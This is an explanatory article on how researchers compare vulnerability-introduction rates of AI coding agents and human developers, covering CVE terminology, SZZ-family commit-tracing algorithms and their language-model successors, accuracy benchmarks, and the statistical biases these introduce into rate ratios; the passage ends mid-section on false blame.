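# Measuring whether AI coding agents introduce vulnerabilities more often than human developers

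## The question and the terms needed to measure it

AI coding agents are programs built on large language models that can read a project's files, edit them, run the tests and return a finished change. They came into wide use in 2025. Both agents and human developers sometimes write code with security flaws, and researchers want to know which introduce them more often. To find out, they search the public histories of open-source projects, run automated scanners over code, or give agents and people the same task.

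Comparing how often AI coding agents and human developers introduce vulnerabilities means counting the vulnerabilities each group introduced and dividing by how much code it wrote. This is difficult because nobody records that a line is vulnerable when it enters a project, and projects keep only patchy records of whether a person or an agent wrote it. Researchers have to reconstruct both facts afterwards, sometimes years later.

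### Flaws, and the public record of them

A bug is any flaw in software. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break the software's security. Most bugs, such as one that makes a calendar show the wrong week, can't be used this way. The CVE Program, the international effort that catalogues vulnerabilities, gives each one a number, such as CVE-2016-3674. Under the program's *Terminology*, a flaw is a vulnerability only if exploiting it damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the component, meaning that someone can read, alter or disable something they should not.

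An advisory is a public notice of a vulnerability, usually with a CVE number. GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, keeps a database of advisories. Each entry may give the vulnerability's severity, the affected versions and the patched versions.

"Weakness" is a looser word. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines it as a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability, and MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a long list of such conditions, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). SQL injection is a well-known entry. A program takes text from a web form, fails to check it properly for dangerous characters, builds a database query out of it and sends the query off, at which point the database runs whatever the attacker typed. Researchers often call any such type of weakness a CWE class. (MITRE itself reserves "class" for one of four levels of generality, from pillar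 down to variant, so two studies that break their results down by CWE may be sorting at different levels.)

Scanners search source code for patterns associated with these weaknesses. A match, called a security smell, is a reason for suspicion that nobody has yet confirmed to be exploitable. Bugs, scanner warnings and confirmed vulnerabilities are therefore different outcomes, and agents could do worse than people on one and better on another.

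### A vulnerability in a project's history

Most open-source projects keep their code in Git, a program that tracks changes to files. Each recorded change, called a commit, has a unique ID, an author, a date and usually a short message, as GitHub's glossary explains. On many projects, outside contributors cannot add commits directly. They open a pull request, a proposed set of commits that the maintainers review and then merge or reject.

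*Towards an Improved Understanding of Software Vulnerability Assessment Using Data-Driven Approaches* (Le, 2022) shows the two commits behind CVE-2016-3674, a vulnerability in XStream, which is a Java library that converts program data to XML and back. Minus signs mark the lines a commit removed, and plus signs mark the lines it added.

```diff
# 30 September 2011
- return new MXParserFactory();
+ return new WstxInputFactory();

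# 7 October 2015
- return new WstxInputFactory();
+ final XMLInputFactory instance = new WstxInputFactory();
+ instance.setProperty(
+     XMLInputFactory.IS_SUPPORTING_EXTERNAL_ENTITIES, false);
+ return instance;
```

An XML document can contain an external entity, a reference to another file whose contents the parser should fetch and insert. If the parser follows these references, an attacker who submits a document can read files on the machine that processes it. The 2011 commit, which switched XStream to a parser with this feature left on, is the introducing commit (papers also call it the vulnerability-contributing or vulnerability-inducing commit). The 2015 commit, which turned the feature off, is the fix commit.

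Nothing in the 2011 commit indicates a security problem. Its message describes an ordinary repair to a driver that had been loading the wrong parser. The two commits are connected by the line that the fix replaced, because Git can show which commit last changed any given line. The line's history cannot show whether the older parser was open to the same attack.

### Who wrote the commit

In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) define a coding agent as a large language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to pursue a goal. The software around the model sends it the task. The model may reply with a request to use a tool, for example to open a file or run the test suite. The software carries out the request, sometimes after asking the user for permission, and returns the result. This repeats until the model's reply marks the task as complete. Some agents then commit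 the change or open the pull request themselves.

Older code-completion tools, by contrast, only suggest the next few lines while a developer types, and they leave no explicit trace in the project's history. Agents often leave a trace called a signature, such as a bot account in the author field or a line in the commit message that names the agent as co-author. Users can switch most signatures off.

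The labels "agent" and "human" are imprecise. A developer may have approved every step of an agent's commit, or nobody may have looked at it until the pull request arrived. The human group usually consists of everything without an agent's signature, so it can include unsigned agent work. For this reason, *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), which compares the two kinds of pull request in Java projects, describes its human group as "primarily rather than exclusively" human-authored.

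### The measurement as a chain

With these terms the measurement comes down to five steps.

1. A flaw becomes known, usually through an advisory.
2. The researcher finds the fix commit.
3. An algorithm, usually from the family known as SZZ, traces the fix back to the introducing commit.
4. The researcher gives that commit an author type, agent or human.
5. The researcher divides each side's count by its exposure, the amount of work over which the vulnerabilities accumulated. Commits, lines, tasks and time are all possible units.

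Vibe Security Radar, a public tracker run by researchers at Georgia Tech, records author type and counts the vulnerabilities linked to AI tools, but does not calculate a rate. Its software loads advisories in bulk, extracts the links to fix commits, traces the lines each fix changed to earlier commits, and checks those commits for the signatures of 40 AI tools. It then uses a language model to assess whether each flagged commit introduced the vulnerability or only touched the same file. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, said in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the cases are a lower bound and not a ratio, because failing to detect AI in a commit does not prove that a person wrote it.

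A vulnerability enters the final count only if it gets through every step, and this gives a simple way to think about bias. Let s(A) be the share of agent-introduced vulnerabilities that make it through, and s(H) the share of human-introduced ones. Then, as long as the author labels are right:

observed ratio of agent rate to human rate = true ratio × s(A) / s(H)

The chain can miss most vulnerabilities without biasing the comparison, as long as it misses the same share on both sides. If it loses 90% of both human and agent vulnerabilities, both rates come out ten times too low, but their ratio is still correct. If it catches 10% of the human ones and only 5% of the agent ones, perhaps because the agents' commits are newer and people have had less time to find the flaws in them, the observed agent-to-human ratio is half the true one. Wrong labels distort the comparison in a more complicated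 way, since a mislabelled commit changes both the count and the exposure on each side.

### Two ways round the tracing

Some researchers skip the advisories and the history and instead run a scanner over commits whose author type is already established. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, did this with the scanner Semgrep. This method gives results without waiting for anyone to find and fix vulnerabilities. But it counts scanner warnings, and it still requires correct author labels and an accurate measure of exposure.

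The other option is an experiment in which agents and people work from the same specification and the researcher examines what each produces. The researcher knows who wrote what, and the exposure is equal by design. The experiment is less realistic, however, because a set task usually lacks the reviewers, old code and years of maintenance that surround a change in a working project.

### Rates, ratios and intervals

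The rate for an author type is the share of its commits that introduced a vulnerability. The rate ratio is the agent rate divided by the human rate. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal, and a ratio of 2 means an agent commit is twice as likely as a human commit to introduce a vulnerability.

Take an invented group of projects over one year.

| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| All commits | 60,000 | 20,000 |
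| Introducing commits | 90 | 40 |
| Rate per 1,000 commits | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Agents introduced vulnerabilities at a lower rate than humans, with a rate ratio of 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75. They still account for most of the introducing commits (90 of 130, or 69%) because they made 75% of all commits.

Shares are easily confused with rates. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) compares the proportions of vulnerabilities that AI and people introduced in each programming language, but these can be converted to rates only if we know how much of the code AI wrote. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) accounts for the amount of work, though for bugs rather than vulnerabilities. It divides the share of human bug fixes where an agent made the previous commit to the same file by the agents' share of all commits. The same calculation on the invented figures, using commits that introduced vulnerabilities instead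 of those previous commits, gives 69% / 75% = 0.92. This differs from the rate ratio because it compares the agents' rate with the overall rate, which includes the agents' own commits, so it moves towards 1 as agents make a larger share of commits.

Many studies report an odds ratio instead, because logistic regression, the standard method for adjusting a yes-or-no outcome for other factors, produces one. The odds are the introducing commits divided by the commits that did *not* introduce anything: 90 / 59,910 for the agents and 40 / 19,960 for the humans. The odds ratio is again 0.75 to two decimal places. The two measures agree when the outcome is rare and come apart when it is common. If a scanner flags 30% of agent commits and 20% of human ones, the rate ratio is 1.5 but the odds ratio is 1.71, and to read the latter as "71% more likely" would be a mistake. (Epidemiologists, who supply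 most of this vocabulary, are stricter with it. The course notes *Measures of Effect/Association* would call a proportion of commits a risk, and keep "rate" for events per unit of time at risk.)

A confidence interval expresses how far chance alone might have moved the result. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For a rare outcome, an approximate interval for the rate ratio needs little more than the two counts of introducing commits:

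ln(0.75) ± 1.96 × √(1/90 + 1/40)

Converted back from logarithms, the interval runs from 0.52 to 1.09. Because it includes 1, even this example, with 80,000 commits, does not establish that the agents' rate is lower. With ten times as many commits and vulnerabilities, the interval would run from 0.67 to 0.84. Its width depends mostly on the number of vulnerabilities, which are scarce, and hardly at all on the number of commits. The formula also assumes that every commit is independent and every link of the chain is sound, so a real interval should be wider.

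### Description and cause

"Are agents riskier?" can mean either whether agent commits, as people now use agents, introduce vulnerabilities at a higher rate than human commits, or whether the same piece of work would be more likely to end up vulnerable if an agent did it. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) calls answering the first kind of question description and answering the second counterfactual prediction, which covers causal questions. In the paper's example, women who smoke during pregnancy differ from women who do not in diet, alcohol use and access to care, so the raw difference in infant mortality between the groups is not the effect of smoking. This problem is called confounding.

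To see how much it matters, suppose some commits in the invented projects are routine (documentation, page layout) and others are sensitive (logins, payments, parsing untrusted input).

| | Agent commits | Introducing | Per 1,000 | Human commits | Introducing | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 48,000 | 36 | 0.75 | 8,000 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Sensitive | 12,000 | 54 | 4.5 | 12,000 | 36 | 3.0 |
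| All | 60,000 | 90 | 1.5 | 20,000 | 40 | 2.0 |

The totals are the same as before, but the agents' rate is one and a half times the human rate on both routine and sensitive work. The agents' overall rate is lower only because four fifths of their commits are routine, compared with two fifths of the humans'.

Both ratios are correct. A security team needs the 0.75 if it wants to know which group of incoming commits carries more risk and knows nothing else about them. A maintainer deciding whether to hand the login page to an agent needs the 1.5, provided that only the kind of work matters. In practice, other differences always matter at least a little, and the projects may be one of them. Milanese and colleagues warn that a comparison pooled across projects mixes differences in agents' contributions with differences in which projects use agents.

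Adjusting for every available variable can also distort the comparison. Hernán and colleagues point out that smoking lowers birthweight, so an analysis that holds birthweight fixed removes part of the harm it is meant to measure, and can even make smoking look protective for small babies. Adjusting for commit size may cause a similar problem. If agents tend to write more code than a person would for the same task, and that extra code introduces the vulnerabilities, then comparing only commits of equal size hides part of the agents' effect.

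Random assignment avoids most of this confounding. If a coin toss decides whether an agent or a person gets each task, any other differences between the two sides are due to chance, so the researcher does not need a full list of confounders. This is the main advantage of setting both sides the same task, although the result then holds only for the tasks, agents and people in the study.

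## How a vulnerability is traced to the commit that introduced it

Advisories often link to the fix commit but rarely name the commit that introduced the vulnerability, so researchers have to work backwards from the fix. Most methods for doing this descend from SZZ, an algorithm named after Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller, who published it in 2005. They designed it for bugs in general, and it assumes that the lines a fix removes caused the bug.

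### The basic algorithm

SZZ starts from a list of fix commits. To find them, researchers search commit messages for words such as "fix" or "bug", or for an issue number from the project's bug tracker. For vulnerabilities, they can often follow a link in the advisory to the fix commit.

The algorithm then compares each fix with the version just before it and picks out the lines that the fix deleted or changed. Git records a changed line as a deletion plus an addition, so "deleted lines" below covers both. The algorithm runs `git blame` on each of these lines to find the commit that last touched it, and treats those commits as candidates. Finally, it drops any candidate newer than the bug report, because a commit made after the report cannot have caused the bug.

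```
for each fix commit F:
    candidates = empty set
    for each line that F deleted or changed:
        C = the last commit before F to touch that line   (git blame)
        if C is older than the bug report:
            add C to candidates
    record candidates as the introducing commits for F
```

*The Technical Debt Dataset* (Lenarduzzi, Saarimäki and Taibi, 2019) gives a real example of SZZ run on Ambari, a program for managing clusters of servers. Commit e8bfdb fixed bug AMBARI-17618 by changing line 188 of `Resource.java`. Blame showed that commit a2d7c9 was the last to change that line before the fix, so SZZ flagged a2d7c9 as the likely source of the bug.

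It often goes less smoothly. Take an invented Java project with a function that sends users the files they ask for.

| Commit | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A | January 2023 | Adds the function `download`, with the line `String path = ROOT+name;` |
| B | May 2023 | Adds a logging line to 40 functions, including `download` |
| C | February 2024 | Renames `ROOT` to `ROOT_DIR`, which changes three lines |
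| D | September 2024 | Puts spaces around the plus sign in the `path` line |
| E | 12 February 2025 | Adds the comment `// TODO: check name` |
| F | 1 March 2025 | Fixes the vulnerability |

Commit A introduced the vulnerability. The function joins whatever name the user sends to the name of a folder. Because `../` means "one folder up", an attacker who asks for `../../passwords` gets a file from outside that folder. A user reported this on 10 February 2025, and commit F repaired it with a function that rejects such names:

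```diff
  byte[] download(String name) {
-     log("download " + name);
-     // TODO: check name
-     String path = ROOT_DIR + name;
+     log("download: " + name);
+     String path = safeJoin(ROOT_DIR, name);
      return read(path);
  }
```

The fix deletes three lines. Blame traces the logging line to commit B, the comment to commit E and the `path` line to commit D. The date filter drops E, so SZZ returns B and D. Neither introduced the vulnerability, since B only added logging and D only added two spaces.

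Researchers score tracing methods by precision, the share of returned commits that actually introduced the vulnerability, and recall, the share of introducing commits that the method returns. Most papers combine the two into one number, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which runs from 0 to 1.

### Variants that step over harmless changes

Most later variants try to get past commits like D. Researchers now call the original B-SZZ, for "basic".

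| Variant | What it does differently | Answer on the invented history |
|---|---|---|
| B-SZZ | (the original) | B, D |
| AG-SZZ | Ignores comments, blank lines and formatting, and follows a line back past such edits | B, C |
| MA-SZZ | Also steps over merges and other bookkeeping commits that leave the program's behaviour alone | B, C |
| RA-SZZ | Also steps over refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does | A, B |
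| R-SZZ | Keeps only the most recent of AG-SZZ's candidates | C |
| L-SZZ | Keeps only the AG-SZZ candidate that changed the most lines | B |

RA-SZZ finds A if its refactoring detectors, which work only on Java, detect the rename. It still returns B, because the developer also reworded the log message in the security fix commit. That gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

Every rule about what to ignore rests on an assumption about where bugs come from, and that assumption can be wrong. On Linux kernel bugs, *LLM4SZZ* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found AG-SZZ slightly worse than the original SZZ, because many of the fixes there concerned only comments or configuration. Real histories also mix several complications at once, which makes it hard to see why a tool failed. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates 279 small artificial histories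 in 17 categories, much like the one above, each with a known answer.

None of the variants in the table can handle a fix that only adds lines, because there are no deleted or changed lines to blame. A-SZZ, which Sahal and Tosun proposed in 2018, instead blames the block of code around the added lines. If commit F had left the old lines unchanged and only added a check that rejects names containing `..`, A-SZZ would trace the surrounding block to A, B and D, which include the right commit and two wrong ones.

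Vulnerability fixes that delete no lines are fairly common. Qi, Wang and colleagues traced 783 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects by hand for *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (2026), and 105 of the fixes deleted no lines.

### Why vulnerabilities need their own version

R-SZZ picks the newest candidate commit because ordinary bugs tend to come from recent changes. Vulnerabilities often go back to early versions of the code, and *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) gives this as the observation behind V-SZZ, which Bao and colleagues published in 2022. They wanted to know which released versions of a program a CVE affects. If the tracing stops at too recent a commit, older vulnerable versions look safe.

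V-SZZ therefore looks for the first commit that contained the vulnerable line, where B-SZZ stops at the last one to touch it. It blames a deleted line, then checks whether the version before that commit already had a similar line. If so, it blames that line too, and repeats until it finds no similar line. Two lines count as similar if they score at least 0.75 on a measure of this kind:

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one line into the other) / (length of the longer line)

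In the invented history, the `path` line has a similarity of 0.93 across commit D and 0.86 across commit C, so V-SZZ continues past both and reaches A. It also returns B, for the same reason as RA-SZZ. In the XStream vulnerability described earlier, the old and new versions of the line changed by the 2011 commit have a similarity of 0.70. V-SZZ would correctly stop there, but the similarity is only slightly too low for it to continue. If the two versions had been more alike, it would have gone on to an older commit unrelated to the flaw.

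A better stopping rule does not help if the search starts from the wrong line. Qi and colleagues show this with a heap overflow, a flaw in which a program reads or writes past the end of a block of memory, in ksmbd, the Linux kernel's file-sharing service. In simplified form the fix looks like this:

```diff
- if (the message is too short for its contents)
+ if (the message is too short for its contents || nt_len < CIFS_ENCPWD_SIZE)
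      return error;
  ...
  ret = authenticate(..., nt_len - CIFS_ENCPWD_SIZE, ...);
```

If a client sends a very small `nt_len`, the subtraction in the last line gives a negative length. The fix extends the existing check so that such messages never reach that line. Because the diff shows the old `if` statement as deleted, SZZ attributes the vulnerability to whoever wrote that statement. The vulnerable statement is the later one that uses `nt_len`, which the fix didn't change. The `if` statement was only an incomplete safeguard.

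Qi and colleagues' own method, D-SZZ, starts from the variable that a fix checks or corrects. They studied 125 security fixes and sorted them into seven patterns, such as adding a check, enlarging a buffer or initialising a variable. When a new fix matches a pattern, D-SZZ finds the statement in the old code that uses the variable and traces it back with the same 0.75 threshold. The method also works when a fix only adds lines. On 557 recent vulnerabilities, D-SZZ found the right commit for 73%, compared with 59% for V-SZZ, but only 29% of the commits it returned were correct.

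### Tracing with language models

The classic variants cannot distinguish a commit that created a flaw from one that only edited the code around it. A language model can read the code to make this distinction, though not always correctly. The methods below differ mainly in which commits they give the model.

**LLM4SZZ** (Tang and colleagues) still uses blame to find candidate commits. A language model receives the fix's commit message and diff, summarises the cause of the bug and discards changed files unrelated to it. The software then gives the model the full text of each changed function, and the model marks the statements that likely caused the bug, which may include lines the fix didn't change.

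The software next tests whether the model can correctly classify the code from just before the fix and just after it as containing the bug or not. If the model gets both right, the software runs git blame on the marked statements and goes through the resulting commits from newest to oldest, while the model looks for one where the bug is present afterwards but not before. If the model fails the test or finds no such commit, it only ranks the suspicious statements, and the software picks the most recent commit that git blame returns for the top few.

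In one Linux example, the kernel looped over a shared list without locking it, so another thread could change the list during the loop. The model marked two lines, which git blame traced to two candidate commits. The newer commit had only changed the text of a printed message, and the model classified the bug as present both before and after it. The older commit had created the file, so LLM4SZZ selected it as the commit that introduced the bug.

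**MAS-SZZ** (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) was written for vulnerabilities. It adds the CVE's description to the input and divides the work among several model agents with different instructions. One agent explains the cause of the vulnerability, and a second checks the explanation against the fix and the description. Others sort the fix's changes into relevant and irrelevant ones and choose the vulnerable statement. The last agent traces that statement back with blame, one commit at a time, and decides at each commit whether the vulnerability is present, instead of using V-SZZ's similarity threshold. When it reaches a version without the vulnerability, it returns the earliest commit that still had it.

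CVE-2018-1322 shows how V-SZZ and MAS-SZZ differ. Apache Syncope, a program for managing user accounts, hid users' security answers but let searches filter and sort by them, so an attacker could work out the answers from the results. The fix added three fields to a list of fields excluded from searches. Git blame traces this list back through three commits, none of which included the security answer in it. V-SZZ stops at the second commit because the line changed too much there to count as similar. MAS-SZZ continues to the third, which the people who labelled the data had also picked.

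**AgentSZZ** (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose each step. The model is given the fix's message and diff, and five tools based on Git commands. It can run `git blame` on lines, open a commit, look for commits that added or removed a given string, follow a function through the history, or search the code as it stood at an earlier point. It is instructed to start with blame, keep searching past refactoring, and consider whether the bug would exist without the candidate commit. It has at most 15 turns.

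In one Linux case, the fix changed a storage driver, but the bug came from a rewrite of a shared library four years earlier. Git blame led only to a refactoring. The model then searched the repository for the function's name, found the library and traced the rewrite. It is still hard to find the introducing commit when it didn't touch any of the files in the fix. AgentSZZ found 43% of the introducing commits in such Linux cases, and LLM4SZZ found 16%. For fixes that only add lines, the figures were 64% and 40%.

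Risse and Böhme's **Simple-SZZ-Agent** collects every commit that touched any file in the fix, sometimes more than a thousand, and gives them to a coding agent as a folder. The agent picks short strings from the fix, typically about 20 characters long, and searches the folder for them, so the method doesn't need git blame. For a Linux fix that only added a null-pointer check, the agent searched for a function name from the commit message and found the commit that had added the function.

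Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the most freedom. In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) gave it the whole repository up to the fix, the fix's message and diff, and a short request to identify the introducing commit, but prescribed no method. In 80% of runs, the agent began by looking through lists of commits and then opened individual ones. Blame made up only 1.3% of its Git commands. The agent also depended little on commit messages, since removing all of them from the history lowered F1 only from 0.77 to 0.75.

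Kondo and colleagues also examined why the more constrained methods missed commits that Claude Code found. In 11 of 15 such cases for LLM4SZZ, blame never supplied the right commit as a candidate, so LLM4SZZ could not have chosen it. Vibe Security Radar's pipeline draws its candidates the same way. A stronger model does not solve this problem. When Risse and Böhme replaced LLM4SZZ's original model with the much more capable Claude Opus 4.5, its F1 on Linux bugs rose only from 0.64 to 0.65.

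Freedom alone does not make an agent accurate, though. Lyu and colleagues tested a general-purpose agent that ran GPT-5-mini with an ordinary command line, and its F1 stayed below 0.3 on every test set. It searched the commit history without settling on an answer. Kondo and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, which may explain much of the difference in results.

### The reported scores

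| Method | Model | Test set | F1 | Best earlier method in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4SZZ | GPT-4o-mini | 1,500 Linux bug fixes | 0.59 | 0.51 (B-SZZ and R-SZZ) |
| AgentSZZ | GPT-5-mini | The same 1,500 fixes | 0.75 | 0.59 (LLM4SZZ) |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 200 Linux bug fixes | 0.81 | 0.64 (LLM4SZZ) |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 79 Java bug fixes | 0.77 | 0.70 (Simple-SZZ-Agent) |
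| MAS-SZZ | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 C and C++ vulnerabilities | 0.74 | 0.71 (V-SZZ) |
| MAS-SZZ | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 Java vulnerabilities | 0.58 | 0.57 (B-SZZ) |
| MAS-SZZ | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 other Java vulnerabilities | 0.38 | 0.23 (LLM4SZZ) |
| D-SZZ | None | 557 recent C and C++ vulnerabilities | 0.41 | 0.39 (Vercation, which uses a language model) |

Comparisons are safest within a row. Even on Linux bugs, LLM4SZZ scores 0.59 in one study and 0.64 in another because the studies use different samples and averaging methods.

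Developers identified most of the introducing commits in the bug test sets. Since 2013, Linux developers have named the introducing commit in many of their fix messages, giving researchers about 76,000 pairs of fixes and introducing commits to test on. The 79 Java fixes come from *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021), which collected 1,930 fixes from many projects whose developers also named the introducing commit.

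A language model could copy the ID of the commit that introduced the vulnerability from the message, so most researchers delete the ID first. Other clues may remain. Kondo and colleagues found that 32 of their 79 messages contained clues such as the date of the faulty change or the feature it had added, and removed those too. Qi and colleagues left the IDs in for their Linux test, where a language-model method called LLMBisect scored 0.66. It scored only 0.37 on the 557 recent vulnerabilities.

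The model may also have seen these fixes and their labels in training and memorised them. Risse and Böhme checked this with 100 Linux fixes that developers made after the model's training data ended. Simple-SZZ-Agent scored 0.82 on them, about the same as before.

The developers' answers are sometimes wrong too. Claude Code disagreed with the recorded answer at least once in 22 of the 79 Java cases. Kondo and colleagues examined each of the 22 and concluded that the agent was wrong in six, the record was wrong in seven, and the other nine had no single clear answer. In four of those nine, one commit added a dormant bug and a later commit triggered it, and the agent and the developer picked different commits. Better searching cannot settle those four cases, because the answer depends on whether introducing a bug is defined as adding it or triggering it.

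After the researchers corrected or removed such cases, Claude Code's F1 on the remaining 67 was 0.94. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because they looked for errors in the record mainly where Claude Code had disagreed with it. They could therefore remove Claude Code's apparent mistakes but were less likely to notice cases where it and the record were both wrong. The corrections also raised Simple-SZZ-Agent's F1 to 0.83.

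LLM4SZZ beat every classic variant on Linux bugs, but it did worse than V-SZZ on vulnerabilities. When Cao and colleagues ran it on 100 C and C++ vulnerabilities, it scored 0.51, compared with 0.71 for V-SZZ. Qi and colleagues also found it less accurate than V-SZZ on vulnerabilities in the text editor Vim and the network tool tcpdump. They observed that LLM4SZZ tends to choose commits close to the fix, which works better for ordinary bugs than for old vulnerabilities. Kondo and colleagues tested Claude Code only on bugs in Java, so its score of 0.94 may not hold for vulnerabilities.

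## How often the tracing is wrong and whom the errors favour

Language-model tracers are recent, and researchers who compare agents with people still use classic SZZ. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) took 2,275 merged agent pull requests and as many human ones from Python projects. They traced later bug fixes back with PyDriller, a Python library for analysing Git histories that includes a near copy of B-SZZ. They could not check the tracing on their own projects, where nobody had recorded which commits introduced the bugs, so they cite an earlier test of PyDriller's version. In that test, it found two thirds of the commits that had introduced bugs (a recall of 0.67), but about three in five of the commits it flagged had not introduced bugs (a precision of 0.39).

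### Two large accuracy tests

Those figures come from *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, by Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, who wanted developers, not researchers, to supply the right answers. To collect the 1,930 fixes described earlier, they searched 19.6 million commits from 2011 to 2020, used automatic rules to cut these to 3,585, and kept only those that two readers both accepted. They tested the SZZ variants on the 1,115 of these fixes in eight common programming languages.

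In *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on 76,046 fixes from the Linux kernel, whose developers name the introducing commit on a line that starts with "Fixes:". Kernel reviewers see these tags along with the rest of the patch, but when the researchers read 383 of the fixes themselves, they found that the tag clearly pointed to the cause of the bug in only 81%. In 4% it named the commit that had added the function in which a bug later appeared, and in 7% the researchers didn't know the kernel well enough to judge.

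| Variant | Precision, many projects | Recall, many projects | Precision, Linux | Recall, Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-SZZ | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| PyDriller | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| AG-SZZ | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| MA-SZZ | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| L-SZZ | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| R-SZZ | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

R-SZZ has the best precision, partly because it returns only one commit per fix and 96% of the Linux fixes have only one introducing commit. SZZ Unleashed had the highest recall in the first test, 0.72, but its precision was 0.09 because it returned long lists of commits for a few fixes.

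Both tests cover bugs in general, not vulnerabilities specifically. They include only fixes whose developers knew where the bug came from, and those bugs may be easier to trace than the rest.

### What SZZ misses

Lyu and colleagues sorted the Linux fixes by what happened when they ran B-SZZ.

| Result | Share of fixes |
|---|---|
| Found every introducing commit | 57.7% |
| Found some but not all | 1.3% |
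| Missed: the fix only adds lines | 17.5% |
| Missed: the introducing commit only deleted lines | 0.5% |
| Missed: further back in the history of a changed line | 4.1% |
| Missed: elsewhere in the history of the same function | 6.6% |
| Missed: elsewhere in the history of the same file | 5.2% |
| Missed: in a different file | 7.2% |

Fixes that only add lines are the largest group of misses. Excluding them raises B-SZZ's recall on Linux from 0.58 to 0.70. In some cases, the introducing commit did not touch the file that was later fixed. In one of these, a developer changed a constant shared by several files, which meant that every file using it needed a unit conversion, but forgot to update one of them. The fix corrected that file.

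SZZ's filters can also discard the right commit after blame has found it. Lyu and colleagues describe such losses but don't measure them, because the kernel has no bug tracker to supply report dates. In the first test, AG-SZZ, which ignores cosmetic changes, had a recall of 0.60, compared with 0.69 for B-SZZ, which gives a rough idea of the size of the loss.

These losses vary by project. Fixes that only add lines made up 17.5% of the Linux fixes but a median of 7.6% in an earlier study of Apache projects. The performance of language-model tracers also varies. Risse and Böhme's Simple-SZZ-Agent scored 0.81 on Linux but only 0.65 on a set of Apache bugs. If agents and people work on different projects, the tracing will therefore miss different shares of their flaws, even if it treats everyone's code alike. Comparing agents with people within each project removes most of this problem.

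### Tangled fixes, refactoring and squashed commits

Much of the false blame comes from developers doing several things in one commit. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020) estimates that only 22% to 38% of the changed lines in a bug-fixing commit help to fix the bug. Much of the rest is documentation and tests. In production code, at least 60% of the changed lines help to fix the bug, so a researcher can avoid a lot of false blame by ignoring test and documentation files. Tracing that includes tests will put extra blame on agents, because they change test files more often. A study by Hora and colleagues, reviewed by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, found that 23% of agent commits change test files, compared with 13% of human ones.

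An updated RA-SZZ, the variant that does the most to ignore refactoring, did poorly in the first accuracy test, with a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.45. The sample was only 80 Java fixes, so the result may not generalise. Reverts can also cause blame to identify the wrong commit. When a developer undoes a change, Git records the restored lines as new, so blame stops at the revert. Rosa and colleagues found a case in which running blame again from the revert led to the right commit.

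Many projects also squash pull requests, combining all the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it. Bock, Mockus and Vasilescu (2026) found in *The Ground Is Shifting* that, among public GitHub projects with more than 1,000 commits, the share using squash merges rose from 18% in 2016 to 39% in 2025. In eight popular projects that squash at least some of their pull requests, between 35% and 65% of merged pull requests had more than one commit.

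Squashing a pull request's commits into one changes the measured rate of vulnerabilities per commit. If one of five commits introduces a vulnerability, the researcher counts one in five when the project keeps them all, but one in one when it squashes them. So if maintainers squash agents' pull requests more often than their own branches, agents will look worse per commit even if their code is no worse. Squashing also hides flaws introduced and repaired within the same pull request, which an unsquashed history can add to the count.

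One remedy is to recover the original commits. *PR-SZZ* (2022) links each squashed commit to the commits that went into it by matching hashes and commit messages. Another remedy is to count pull requests on both sides and ask which of them introduced the flaw. *SZZ in the Time of Pull Requests* (2022) tests SZZ on sets of commits and also looks for irrelevant commits to remove from each set before tracing.

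### What false blame does to the ratio

The earlier formula, true ratio × s(A) / s(H), accounts only for vulnerabilities that the chain loses. Tracing also wrongly counts some commits that introduced no vulnerability, and these errors distort the ratio even when they affect AI and human commits equally.

Suppose that 0.4% of human commits and 0.6% of agent commits introduce a vulnerability, so the true ratio is 1.5. These rates are invented, but the recall and precision are PyDriller's. Among 100,000 human commits, 400 introduce a vulnerability, and the tracing finds 268 of them. At a precision of 0.39, it also wrongly flags about 420 other commits, or 0.42% of the total. The middle column below assumes that the tracing wrongly flags agent commits at the same rate. The last column assumes that it wrongly flags them at twice that rate because they are larger.

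| | Human | Agent, equal false blame | Agent, double false blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.40% | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| Correctly blamed (67% of the true rate) | 0.27% | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| Wrongly blamed | 0.42% | 0.42% | 0.84% |
| Measured rate | 0.69% | 0.82% | 1.24% |
| Measured ratio to human | | 1.2 | 1.8 |

With equal false blame, a real difference of 50% shrinks to about 20%. As long as recall and false blame per commit are the same on both sides, the general rule is:

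measured ratio = 1 + precision × (true ratio − 1)

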